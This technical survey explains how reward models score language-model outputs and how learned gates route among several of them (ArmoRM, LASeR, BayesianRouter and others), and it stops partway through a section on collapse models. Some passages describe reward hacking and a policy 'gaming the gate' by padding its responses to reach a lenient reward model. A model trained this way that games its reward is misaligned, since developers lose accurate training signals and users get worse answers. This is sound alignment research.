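# Learned Routing Among Reward Models: Which One Judges an Input, and Who Decides

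## Why use several reward models, and what a gate does

Developers can train a language model with a reward model, which scores or compares the language model's responses as a stand-in for human judgment. Some systems use several reward models and route among them with a gate, a small learned function that selects the reward model for a given input or sets how much each score counts. What the language model learns then depends on both the reward models and the gate's output. That output depends on how developers trained the gate and, in some designs, on the language model's own responses.

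### From human comparisons to a training score

Developers usually train a language model in three stages, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. They first train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. They then train it on example answers, mostly from human experts, and finally on people's judgments of competing answers. In this last stage, the model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x.

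The judgments come as comparisons. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology and a reasonable explanation; the rejected one suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it. People cannot compare every pair of responses that a policy produces during training, so developers fit a reward model R, which turns a prompt and a response into one number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects such numbers to comparisons:

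P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The formula follows exactly if a person perceives the worth of each response with some random error, and the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

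Predicted preferences depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these preferences unchanged. A reward model's scores therefore have no natural zero, and two separately trained reward models may also spread their scores over different ranges. This is harmless when each model is used alone but becomes a problem when their scores are added together.

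A developer can use the reward model in reinforcement learning, which raises the policy's average score while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter way. For any reward model, the policy that best trades score against penalty has a known form: its probabilities are those of the starting model, multiplied by e^(R/β) and rescaled to sum to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in the difference. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO loss:

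L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response labeled "better", and y_l is the response labeled "worse". The policy π is trained to lower L. π_ref is a frozen reference model (normally the policy before training), β sets how strongly training holds the policy to that reference, and E is the average over all the comparisons in the data.

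At the start the policy equals the reference, so the bracket inside σ is zero and the loss on each comparison is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy is now ten times as likely as the reference to produce one of the two responses, with the other unchanged. If that response is labelled "better", the loss is 0.58. With the labels swapped, it is 0.81. The loss is therefore low when the policy already favours the response labelled "better" more than the reference does. It contains no information about whether the label is right, which matters because some gates learn from this loss.

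In its original form, DPO needs no separate reward model because people supply the labels. The "online" form, which Wu and Lu (2025) describe in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, does use one. The policy writes fresh responses, a reward model labels one of them as better, and the policy is trained on the labeled responses with the DPO loss. The policy receives only the label from the reward model.

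### Why developers keep more than one

Reward models have different strengths. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average in their June 2025 ranking, but it scored 77.6% in mathematics, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 89.8%. The Skywork model also scored lower on factual accuracy than the model with the second-best average, 84.6% to 87.2%.

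The same unevenness appears among small reward models. Wu and Lu measured how often each model in a pool of four (a pool is the set of models a gate can choose from) picked the better response in pairs from that benchmark.

| Domain | Mistral-RM | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | GRM-gemma2-2B | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 75.44 | **84.33** | 80.04 | 77.64 |
| Precise instructions | 59.22 | 68.44 | 67.38 | **70.92** |
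| Mathematics | 78.76 | 81.18 | 79.03 | **90.05** |
| Safety | 85.10 | 96.00 | **97.60** | 92.70 |
| Staying on topic | 75.61 | **95.73** | 90.85 | 92.38 |
| All pairs | 77.61 | **87.65** | 85.88 | 85.34 |

The smallest model scores highest on mathematics, by almost nine points, although it ranks third overall, so a gate that recognised mathematics prompts could gain by sending them to that model. How much more a gate could gain is harder to estimate. Wu and Lu kept only pairs that at least one of the four models judged correctly, so a perfect gate would score 100%, but that figure overstates what a gate could achieve in practice. If four models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on about 94% of pairs, and no gate could learn which one to trust.

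Reward models also have different biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer more than twice as long. All five showed a length bias, but in different directions. An older model did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but usually scored the padded correct answers above the wrong ones. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove any preference for long answers, penalized padding so heavily that they more often ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

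The two kinds of model err in opposite directions, which is a good reason to keep both. But Fein and colleagues also tested answers that began with an admission of doubt, and all five models made the same kind of error. Each model usually scored a blunt wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. Choosing among the five models can't correct this error because they all share it.

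Some of the differences concern values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words of agency, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words of communion, such as "love", lower. The gap was medium-sized and persisted when both kinds of model learned from the same human comparisons. Reward models normally score paragraphs, so the effect on a finished policy could be smaller or larger than these one-word rankings suggest. Still, a developer who adds a second reward model for its skill at some task may unintentionally add different values too.

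*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) gives disagreement between people as a reason for using several reward models, alongside differences between tasks. The Bradley–Terry formula assigns each response one score, regardless of who is judging. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 30% prefer B. The best-fitting reward model scores A higher by 0.85, because σ(0.85) is 0.7. The minority's preference only makes A's lead somewhat smaller, and when that reward model labels pairs for DPO, it marks A as better every time. A developer can instead fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. This preserves the disagreement but doesn't settle whose reward model should count on a given prompt.

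Using several reward models can also help guard against reward hacking, in which training against a flawed score raises the score while the responses get worse by the standard it was meant to represent. Exploiting the flaws of any one model is harder when a policy is trained against several, at least where their flaws differ.

### The price of scoring with all of them

The simplest way to use a pool is an ensemble, in which every reward model scores every input and a fixed rule, such as the mean or the minimum, combines the scores. Larger pools need more computation and memory. Nguyen and colleagues drew 30 responses to each prompt and had four reward models of about seven billion parameters each, so an ensemble had to hold all four in memory and compute 120 scores per prompt, compared with 30 for a single reward model. On a set of school mathematics problems, training with averaged scores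 took about twice as long as training with one selected reward model at a time.

Averaging can also make judgments worse, because it includes reward models that are poor at the task. Nguyen and colleagues measured how closely their four reward models agreed about pairs of answers to exam questions, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The two strongest at reasoning had an agreement of 0.77, while one of those two and the weakest of the four had an agreement of only 0.43. *RLAR*, a 2026 paper on reward selection, averaged the scores of more and more models from a public leaderboard and found that accuracy had dropped markedly once the average included fifty.

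But an ensemble can beat the best single model. In Wu and Lu's measurements, a majority vote of the four reward models was right on 83.2% of test pairs similar to those used to train their gate, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On *RewardBench 2*, the vote was right on 85.6% of pairs and the best single model on 87.7%. This is probably because the four models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other on the first set, while on *RewardBench 2* one model was ten points behind the best and still had an equal vote.

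### Soft and hard routing

A gate replaces the fixed rule with one that varies by input. In soft routing it gives each reward model a weight and adds up the scores:

R(x, y) = Σ g_k(x) R_k(x, y)

R_k is the score from reward model k, and g_k(x) is the weight that the gate assigns to it for prompt x. The weights are normally zero or more and sum to one. An ordinary average is the special case in which the weights are always equal. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), who developed the soft-routing system ArmoRM, thought fixed weights were too rigid. They argued in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that safety should have a large weight when a prompt could easily draw out a dangerous response, but hardly matters when a prompt asks for help with mathematics, where helpfulness should dominate.

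In hard routing, the gate selects one reward model, which is like giving that model a weight of one and all the others zero. Only the selected model has to run, so the compute per response stays near that of a single reward model however large the pool grows. LASeR and Wu and Lu's BayesianRouter both use hard routing. Soft routing over separate reward models doesn't reduce computation in this way, because each model has to run to produce a score before the scores can be weighted.

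Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while response B scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. The weights given to helpfulness and safety determine which response gets the higher overall score.

| Weight on helpfulness / safety | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.59 | A |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.68 | B |

The winner changes even though the reward models stay the same. A wins when the helpfulness weight is above 0.6, and B wins when it is below. Under hard routing, A wins if the gate picks the helpfulness model, and B wins if it picks the safety model. In DPO training, a change of winner swaps y_w and y_l, so the same two responses push the policy in the opposite direction.

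The example also shows why the range of the scores matters. Suppose the safety model scores out of ten, so that A gets 2 and B gets 8, and the weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3. A now totals 1.23 and B totals 2.75. Helpfulness still has the larger weight, but the safety scores determine the ranking. To interpret a gate's weights as priorities, a reader has to know the scale of each model's scores.

### Where the idea comes from

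Gates of this kind come from the mixture of experts, which *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces back to 1991. Many current language models contain mixture-of-experts layers. In these layers, a gate scores a set of small networks, called experts, for each token. The layer runs only the few experts that score highest and adds their outputs in proportion to the gate's weights. Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, has 384 experts and uses eight per token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which made the design practical at scale, gives the layer's output as y = Σ G(x)_i E_i(x), the same form as the soft-routing formula.

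Despite this likeness, the two are trained very differently. Experts and gate learn together, from the same error in predicting text. *EMO* (2026), a recent model of this type, is also trained with a load-balancing term, which pushes the gate to spread its inputs evenly. Shazeer and colleagues had seen why this is useful when their gate tended to settle on the same few experts, which then received more training, improved faster, and so were sent still more inputs.

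Developers of reward-model pools, by contrast, often keep the reward models frozen. A frozen reward model doesn't improve when the gate chooses it, so this spiral cannot occur. If the gate still settles on one reward model, there must be another cause, such as the gate's training signal (the quantity that training pushes the gate to increase) or changes in the policy. The next word of the actual text exposes an expert's errors, but frozen reward models have no such check. If a gate picks the wrong reward model for a pair of responses, the wrong verdict becomes the label, and nothing in the training data contradicts it unless someone compares it with a human judgment.

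### Three ways a gate can fail

A policy games the gate when its outputs lead the gate to choose a reward model that favours the policy. Suppose a gate takes the responses as input and sends anything resembling computer code to a lenient reward model. Responses with needless snippets of code then earn high scores, and training makes them more frequent. The policy need not intend this. Gaming the gate exploits the choice of reward model, whereas ordinary reward hacking exploits a flaw in one reward model's scoring. It can happen only if the policy's outputs affect the gate, either through what the gate takes as input or through what it learns from.

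Exclusion means that the reward model representing a group has no effect on the outcome when that group disagrees with the others. Collapse means that the gate sends nearly all inputs to one reward model regardless of their content. Lopsided use alone is not collapse, because if nine in ten prompts are about mathematics, a good gate may well send nine in ten to the reward model best at mathematics.

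Measuring utilisation, the share of inputs or of weight that each reward model receives, reveals collapse but can miss exclusion entirely. Suppose a pool has two reward models, one fitted to a majority's comparisons and one to a minority's. Out of 100 prompts, the two models rank the responses alike on 80 and disagree on 20. The gate sends 50 prompts to each model, but all 20 disputed prompts go to the majority's. Utilisation is even, yet removing the minority's model and sending every prompt to the majority's would not change any labels.

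Soft routing can produce the same result even when both reward models get equal weight on every prompt. Suppose that wherever the two disagree, the majority's model scores A 0.6 above B and the minority's scores B 0.4 above A. The weighted sum then favours A by 0.1 every time. Li similarly observes that an even load across the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer does not necessarily mean they have specialised in anything useful.

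Collapse excludes every group whose reward model stops receiving inputs and would have judged them differently. A policy could cause collapse through gaming, by making one lenient reward model look like the right choice for every input. Once the gate has collapsed, the policy's outputs no longer affect which reward model judges them, and the remaining risk is the familiar one of training against a single reward model. Gaming can also leave utilisation as even as before, if it shifts some inputs towards one reward model and others away from it.

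## How existing reward routers are built, and who sets their choices

Some developers fit the gate to labelled examples before the policy's training starts and then keep it fixed, so it can only repeat patterns in those labels. Others keep updating the gate while the policy trains, using the policy's training loss as feedback, so the gate also depends on how the policy develops.

### Gates fitted to fixed labels

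ArmoRM is a single network built on an existing reward model, which is itself based on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear layer on top with 19 outputs, one for each quality rated in eight datasets, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They used ratings rather than comparisons because comparisons discard information. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. All 19 scores come from one pass through the network, so ArmoRM avoids the extra computation that soft routing usually requires.

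The gate is a small network with three hidden layers. Its input is the large network's internal representation at the prompt's last token, and a softmax function turns its 19 outputs into positive weights that sum to one. Because the input doesn't include the response, all responses to the same prompt get the same weights, and a policy cannot change the weights by writing its answer differently. In a conversation, though, the prompt includes the earlier turns, some of which the policy may have written.

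Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. Weights that are never negative cannot cancel a bias that most scores share, so Wang and colleagues corrected each score before weighting it:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verbosity

They chose each λ_i so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with the verbosity score on one reference dataset, UltraFeedback. The correction therefore holds on average over that dataset. For example, a corrected score could still favour or penalise long answers on mathematics prompts alone.

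To train the gate, Wang and colleagues froze everything else except a scaling factor β and used the Bradley–Terry loss on ten datasets of comparisons. For one comparison, let d_i be the amount by which corrected score i favours the response labelled "better", and let D = Σ g_i d_i be that response's lead under the current weights. The loss is −log σ(βD). Working out its slope shows that a training step changes the gate's output for objective i, before the softmax, in proportion to

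g_i (d_i − D)

An objective thus gains weight if it scored the labelled winner above the loser by more than the current mixture did. Suppose safety and helpfulness have equal weights, safety scores the winner 0.3 higher, and helpfulness scores the loser 0.1 higher. Then D is 0.1, and the step raises the gate's output for safety in proportion to 0.5 × 0.2 and lowers its output for helpfulness by the same amount. Similar prompts will get similar weights afterwards. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count for more on dangerous prompts but did not program this in, so the gate learns it only to the extent that the labels in the ten datasets imply it.

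In June 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, the first benchmark built for reward models. A reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3, and the model ArmoRM started from scored 83.6. ArmoRM's gain over its starting model can't all be attributed to the gate, because ArmoRM also learned from the ratings in eight datasets.

*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) used hard routing to keep tasks from interfering with one another. A reward model trained only on role-play comparisons ranked 56.7% of role-play test pairs correctly, and adding chitchat and creative writing to its training data lowered this to 52.0%. Quan's gate therefore sorts each input into one of five categories (text creation, role-play, chitchat, and questions about objective or subjective knowledge) and passes it to that category's reward model. Quan trained the gate on category labels and then froze it. The gate has to send every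 input to one of the five categories, even a translation request, which fits none of them.

Each category's reward model has a second layer of experts. For role-play, Quan named six abilities, including empathy and conversational sense, and trained an adapter (a small add-on to a frozen network) for each. Another small network merges the adapters' internal representations into one score, so this layer has no weights that a reader could interpret as priorities. Ernie Bot, a commercial language model, supplied the comparisons for each ability. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and Quan discarded the pairs on which the two verdicts differed. For the overall comparisons, pairs of human annotators agreed 74% of the time on average and discussed each case until they reached a consensus. These discussions probably removed some careless errors, but they also removed real differences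 of opinion from the training data.

Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, compared gates inside and outside the reward model. Their MoRE design puts a mixture-of-experts layer inside one small reward model. The gate scores the experts, adds random noise to the scores, and uses the two experts that score highest. The gate and the experts are trained together on all the data, so nobody assigns a domain to any expert. In RODOS, an outside gate selects among five separate reward models, one per domain. ARLISS works the same way, except that the gate and the reward models are adapters on one shared language model, which reduces the total parameter count from 1,110 million to 197 million.

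"Domain" in this work means dataset. One dataset, from Anthropic, supplied 57% of the training examples, and the smallest supplied 4%. The outside gate learns to recognise which dataset a prompt resembles, and this signal contains no information about how well the matching reward model performs. In one of the datasets, HellaSwag, the task is to pick the right ending for a passage. With RODOS, the right ending scored higher than a wrong one in 49.75% of cases, which is no better than chance. A single large reward model trained on all five datasets did no better, so routing probably did not reduce accuracy here. But a gate trained to match prompts to datasets would send HellaSwag prompts to the HellaSwag model however badly that model performed.

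A more direct training signal is whether each reward model judged correctly. Nguyen and colleagues trained a gate this way as a baseline for LASeR. They ran their four reward models on the 2,985 labelled pairs of RewardBench and recorded which model ranked each pair correctly by the widest margin. They then trained a classifier to predict that model from the prompt. The margin is a questionable criterion because reward models spread their scores over different ranges, so of two equally accurate models, the one with the wider spread will get more prompts.

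All these gates assume that each comparison has one right answer. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assumed instead that the comparisons come from several hidden groups of people, each with its own reward function R_k:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ f_k(x) σ(R_k(A) − R_k(B))

The gate's weight f_k(x) estimates what share of the people who would judge prompt x belong to group k. This formula adds probabilities, whereas ArmoRM adds scores. A probability cannot exceed one, so a group with extreme scores cannot gain influence beyond its weight. Shen and colleagues trained the gate and the reward functions together on ordinary comparisons, with an extra term that pushes the weights for each prompt towards equality.

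They then retrained the gate with about 50 examples for each quality a user might want, such as clarity or humour. Each example came with a short description of the user's wishes. For each example, the method takes the probability that each group's reward function gave to the user's actual choice and raises it to a power set by the developers. It multiplies the group's weight by the result, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. For example, if the power is one and two groups start with equal weights, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 produce new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The gate learns to produce these weights from the prompt and the description.

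A user can therefore influence this gate by saying what they want, which is not possible with the other gates described here. In the experiments, however, the "groups" did not correspond to populations of people. Shen and colleagues made many of the comparisons from ratings of separate qualities, and they acknowledge that the user descriptions were partly synthetic.

### LASeR: a gate that learns from the policy's loss

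LASeR starts without any labels that show which reward model suits which prompt. It treats the choice as a bandit problem: the gate repeatedly picks one reward model, observes a payoff for that model only, and has to balance trying models against using the best so far. Nguyen and colleagues built the pool from four strong models in RewardBench. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy processes 16 prompts. Its internal representation of each prompt's last token, a list of 4,096 numbers, serves as the prompt's embedding, and the average of the 16 embeddings is the context c.
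2. The gate picks one reward model for the whole batch.
3. The policy writes 30 responses to each prompt, the chosen reward model scores them, and LASeR forms ten pairs per prompt, with the higher-scoring response labelled "better".
4. The policy trains on these pairs.
5. LASeR flips the sign of the training loss, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and records it as the chosen reward model's payoff.

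The gate uses a bandit algorithm called LinUCB, which picks the reward model k with the highest value of

cᵀθ_k + α √(cᵀ A_k⁻¹ c), where θ_k = A_k⁻¹ b_k

The first term is the expected payoff. It comes from a linear regression, fitted separately for each reward model, of past payoffs on past contexts. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large if the gate has rarely used this reward model on contexts like c. The constant α sets the size of the bonus. After a payoff r, LASeR updates only the chosen model's records:

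A_k ← A_k + c cᵀ and b_k ← b_k + r c

The matrix A_k records the contexts in which the gate has used reward model k, and the vector b_k records those contexts, each multiplied by its payoff.

In a simple example, every context is the number 1 and α = 1. A_k is then one plus the number of times the gate has used model k, and b_k, if it starts at zero, is the sum of that model's payoffs. The gate has used model P eight times for a total payoff of 5.4, so P's expected payoff is 5.4/9 = 0.60 and its bonus is 1/√9 = 0.33. It has used model Q three times for a total payoff of 2.0, so Q's expected payoff is 0.50 and its bonus is 0.50. The gate picks Q because its score, the sum of the two, is 1.00 and P's is 0.93, although Q's expected payoff is lower. If Q's next payoff is only 0.2, its score falls to 0.89, and the gate sends the next batch to P.

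No human judgment enters this loop. For most tasks the loss is the DPO loss. For reasoning tasks, Nguyen and colleagues added a second term, which is low when the policy gives the preferred responses high probability. They justify this payoff by arguing that informative and consistent labels help the policy separate good responses from bad ones, which lowers the loss. In one passage they describe the payoff as the amount by which the loss fell, but their formula uses the loss after training on the batch, which can be low simply because the policy agreed with the labels from the start.

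The rescaling compares each loss with all earlier ones. A payoff below the 20th percentile of past payoffs counts as 0, one above the 80th percentile counts as 1, and those in between are scaled linearly. A reward model's score may therefore depend on when it is used. LASeR trains in rounds, and at the start of each round the policy equals its reference model, so the DPO loss is about 0.69 whichever reward model supplies the labels. If the loss tends to fall during a round, a reward model that the gate uses late will look better than one it used early. LASeR uses only one reward model per batch, so it can't compare two under the same conditions.

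The policy determines this gate's payoff, because the loss depends on the probabilities the policy assigns to its own responses, and it also produces the gate's context. As training changes the policy, the embedding of a given prompt changes too, so A_k and b_k gradually mix contexts from different versions of the policy. LASeR never discounts the old ones. The gate's input doesn't include the responses, because the gate picks a reward model before the policy writes them.

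How prompts are batched also matters, because an average over 16 unrelated prompts describes none of them well. For WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Nguyen and colleagues used an existing classifier to sort the prompts into five categories, such as coding and creative writing, and filled each batch from a single category. LASeR's gate therefore chose a reward model for prompts that the classifier had already grouped.

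### BayesianRouter: human labels first, then the policy's loss

Wu and Lu designed BayesianRouter partly in response to LASeR. They objected that prompts in one batch may need different reward models, that LASeR starts without information about the reward models in its pool, and that in their runs LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches. BayesianRouter chooses a reward model for each pair of responses and learns about the pool before policy training begins.

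For this preparation, Wu and Lu ran all four reward models in their pool on 50,402 human-labeled pairs and recorded which models agreed with each label. A small language model encodes the prompt x with each of the two responses, giving vectors e and e′. Another small network turns e + e′ and |e − e′| into a single vector h that describes the pair. Neither the sum nor the absolute difference changes if the responses are swapped, so their order can't affect the choice of reward model.

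Each reward model k also gets a vector E_k, and its estimated ability on a pair is the product h·E_k. Wu and Lu fitted these vectors with the Bradley–Terry formula, this time applied to reward models instead of responses. Wherever model k agreed with the human label and model j did not, training lowers

−log σ(h·E_k − h·E_j)

The formula cannot use pairs that all four models judged correctly or all judged wrongly. Wu and Lu added a second task so that the network could learn from those pairs too. In this task, the network predicts separately for each reward model whether that model will agree with the label.

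During policy training, the gate keeps updating its estimate of the payoff from each reward model. It treats the payoff as h·w_k plus random noise, where w_k is an unknown vector. The estimate of w_k is a normal distribution with mean μ_k and covariance V_k, a matrix that describes the uncertainty in each direction. The mean starts at E_k, so what the gate learned from the human labels becomes its prior, the distribution it uses before it has observed any payoffs.

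The gate chooses a reward model by Thompson sampling. It draws one random w_k from each model's distribution and picks the model with the largest h·w_k. A model with a slightly lower mean can still win, and it wins more often if its distribution is wider. The gate makes new draws for every pair, so two nearly identical pairs in one batch can go to different reward models. LinUCB is deterministic, so the same context leads to the same choice until an update changes the records.

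After each batch, the gate updates its belief about each reward model that it used:

V_new⁻¹ = V⁻¹ + Σ h_i h_iᵀ

μ_new = V_new (V⁻¹ μ + Σ r_i h_i)

The sums run over the pairs that the reward model labelled, and r_i is the payoff from pair i. Wu and Lu set the noise variance to 1, so it drops out. The new mean balances the old mean against the observed payoffs, and the covariance shrinks in every direction where the gate has data.

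How far the gate follows the human labels depends on the prior's variance, which Wu and Lu set to 0.02. For an h of length one, this gives the prior the same influence as 1/0.02 = 50 observed payoffs. Suppose model P starts with a mean of 0.7 and model Q with 0.6, so Q wins about 31% of the draws. If P then labels 50 such pairs with an average payoff of 0.5, its mean falls to 0.6, and the two models become equally likely to win the next draw. Wu and Lu's main training run produced about 80,000 pairs, so for common kinds of pair, the policy's loss could come to outweigh what the gate had learned from people.

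The payoff is again the negative DPO loss, but Wu and Lu first measure it against the batch's average loss. Because the 64 pairs in a batch may have gone to different reward models, this comparison removes most of the timing problem in LASeR. They then rescale the result to between 0 and 1, as LASeR does.

A mismatch remains between the prior and the payoffs. Wu and Lu argue that E_k and w_k play closely aligned roles, since both turn h into a score for a reward model. But the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every E_k would leave its predictions unchanged. The starting scores may therefore lie well outside the range of the payoffs. If they lie above it, each use of a reward model lowers its score, and the gate switches to the others. If they lie below it, each use raises the score and makes the gate more likely to choose that model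 again.

The policy influences routing more directly here than in LASeR, because the gate's input includes the policy's responses. A change in how the policy writes can therefore change which reward model scores the result. But the encoder is separate from the policy, so a given text produces the same h throughout training.

### Fixed rules for when to consult another judge

A router can also use a fixed criterion. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined one fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. The reward model compares two responses directly, and it also computes an uncertainty score:

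u = √(1 + λ φᵀ V φ)

The vector φ describes the pair, the constant λ sets the scale, and the matrix V gives small values in directions that the training data covered well. If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1. The expression φᵀVφ has the same form as the expression under the square root in LinUCB's bonus, and both measure how unfamiliar an input is. LinUCB's bonus encourages trying a reward model on unfamiliar inputs, whereas Xu and colleagues avoid relying on one for them.

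The uncertainty score helps identify the reward model's errors. On RewardBench, the reward model alone judged 87.3% of pairs correctly. When Xu and colleagues sent the most uncertain 24% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose to 90.6%, compared with 88.2% when they sent the same number of pairs at random.

Xu and colleagues chose the threshold, but the share of pairs above it also depends on the data. At a threshold of 1.35, the system sent the judge 24.1% of RewardBench pairs, 26.7% of the pairs in another benchmark, and only 6.6% of the pairs from policy training. The policy can affect how often the system consults the judge, because that depends on how much the policy's responses differ from the reward model's 6,766 training pairs.

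The score u measures how unfamiliar a pair is, not how much people disagree about it. Suppose the training data contains many pairs of a certain type, and annotators split 70 to 30 on them. Such pairs are familiar, so u is low, and the reward model's verdict, which follows the majority, stands. Xu and colleagues intended this, reasoning that a stronger judge can make up for missing training data but can't do much about a split inherent in human preferences. They also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators. If u were used to choose those pairs, people would mostly judge unusual responses, and familiar disputes would still go to the reward model.

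Some systems with several rewards change the weights during training without a learned gate. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sets each reward's weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its scores in the current batch divided by their mean. The idea is that the policy has little left to learn from a reward on which all responses score about the same. If the scores for correctness average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and those for format average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the coefficients are 0.1 and 0.5, and format gets 83% of the weight. The formula is fixed, but its inputs come from the policy's responses, and developers can multiply the resulting weights by priorities of their own. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also adjusts weights during training, with rules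 based on the trade-offs the policy has reached so far or on the gradients of the objectives.

### Who decides what

Developers settle the pool of reward models, the input and the training signal beforehand, and the gate only computes from these which model judges the input. Changing the training signal can change the gate's choices even when the pool stays the same. Wu and Lu tested this in a simulation with known correct labels, using a version of their gate without the human-label prior. When they replaced the usual payoff with one that compares the chosen reward model's loss with the average loss across the pool, the share of correct labels rose from 85.7% to 87.7%.

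The choice of pool can matter even more, because a gate can only pick reward models that are in the pool. Both LASeR and BayesianRouter take their pools from public rankings, which are based on how often a reward model scores the response labeled correct above the alternatives. A reward model fitted to a minority's comparisons loses points wherever the minority disagrees with the benchmark's labels, so a developer who picks from the top of the ranking is unlikely to include it.

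People outside the development team mostly contribute to these systems as annotators, and their labels matter only where the developers use them. Human labels shape the gate's starting point in BayesianRouter, but in LASeR they have no effect on the gate once the developers have picked the pool of reward models. Nguyen and colleagues say that LASeR does not explicitly address issues including safety, fairness and bias in the selection of reward models. A developer could instead assign reward models by a written rule, which other people could at least read and dispute.

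In the table, "only through labels" means that members of a group may have been among the annotators, but the design gives the group no separate say.

| System | Who picks the pool | Gate's input | What trains the gate | Does it change during policy training? | Do affected groups have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Developers, from qualities rated in eight datasets | Prompt | Comparisons in ten datasets | No | Only through labels |
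| DMoERM | Developer, one reward model for each of five task categories | Text to be classified | Category labels | No | Only through labels, after annotators reach consensus |
| MoRE | Developers set the number of experts; training shapes them | Prompt and response | Comparisons in five datasets | No | Only through labels |
| RODOS, ARLISS | Developers, one reward model per dataset | Prompt | Which dataset the prompt came from | No | No |
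| MiCRo | Developers set the number of groups; training shapes them | Prompt and the user's stated wishes | Comparisons, then about 50 examples per quality | No, but developers can retrain it for new users | Individual users can state their wishes |
| LASeR | Developers, from a public ranking | Average of the policy's embeddings of 16 prompts | The policy's training loss | Yes, after every batch | No |
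| BayesianRouter | Developers, from a public ranking | Prompt and both responses | 50,402 labelled pairs, then the policy's training loss | Yes, after every batch | Only through labels |
| Uncertainty routing (Xu and colleagues) | Developers, one reward model and one judge | Prompt and both responses | 6,766 labelled pairs; developers set the threshold | No, but the share sent to the judge can | Only through labels |
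| SAW | Developers | Mean and spread of each reward in the batch | Nothing; the formula is fixed | The weights do, the formula does not | No |

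## What mathematical models predict about collapse and self-confirming choice

Unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, frozen reward models cannot improve by being chosen, but a gate can still repeat a choice because of that choice's own effects. Mathematical models help show that some of these feedback loops require options that learn, while others require only a gate that stops testing its alternatives or a policy that adapts to whichever reward model scores it.

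### A choice that raises its own chances

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduced the problem to two experts with scores r_1 and r_2. At each step the gate picks one expert at random, and the probability of picking expert 1 is

p_1 = e^(r_1/T) / (e^(r_1/T) + e^(r_2/T))

The temperature T sets how weakly the gate responds to a difference in scores, so a high T keeps the choice close to even. The chosen expert's score rises by a small amount proportional to a, and both scores decay towards zero at rate γ. When the steps are small, expert 1's lead, y = r_1 − r_2, follows

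dy/dt = a·tanh(y/2T) − γy + h

The term tanh(y/2T) equals the difference between the two experts' shares of the choices. The constant h stands for any outside advantage that expert 1 has, such as a skew in the data.

Suppose first that h is zero. For a small lead y, tanh(y/2T) is close to y/2T, so the lead changes at the rate (a/2T − γ)y. It dies out if a is below 2γT and grows if a is above. With γ = 0.1 and T = 1, the threshold is 0.2. If a is 0.15, a lead of 0.1 gains 0.0075 per unit of time and loses 0.01 to decay, so the gate returns to balance. If a is 0.3, the same lead gains 0.015 and still loses 0.01, so it grows.

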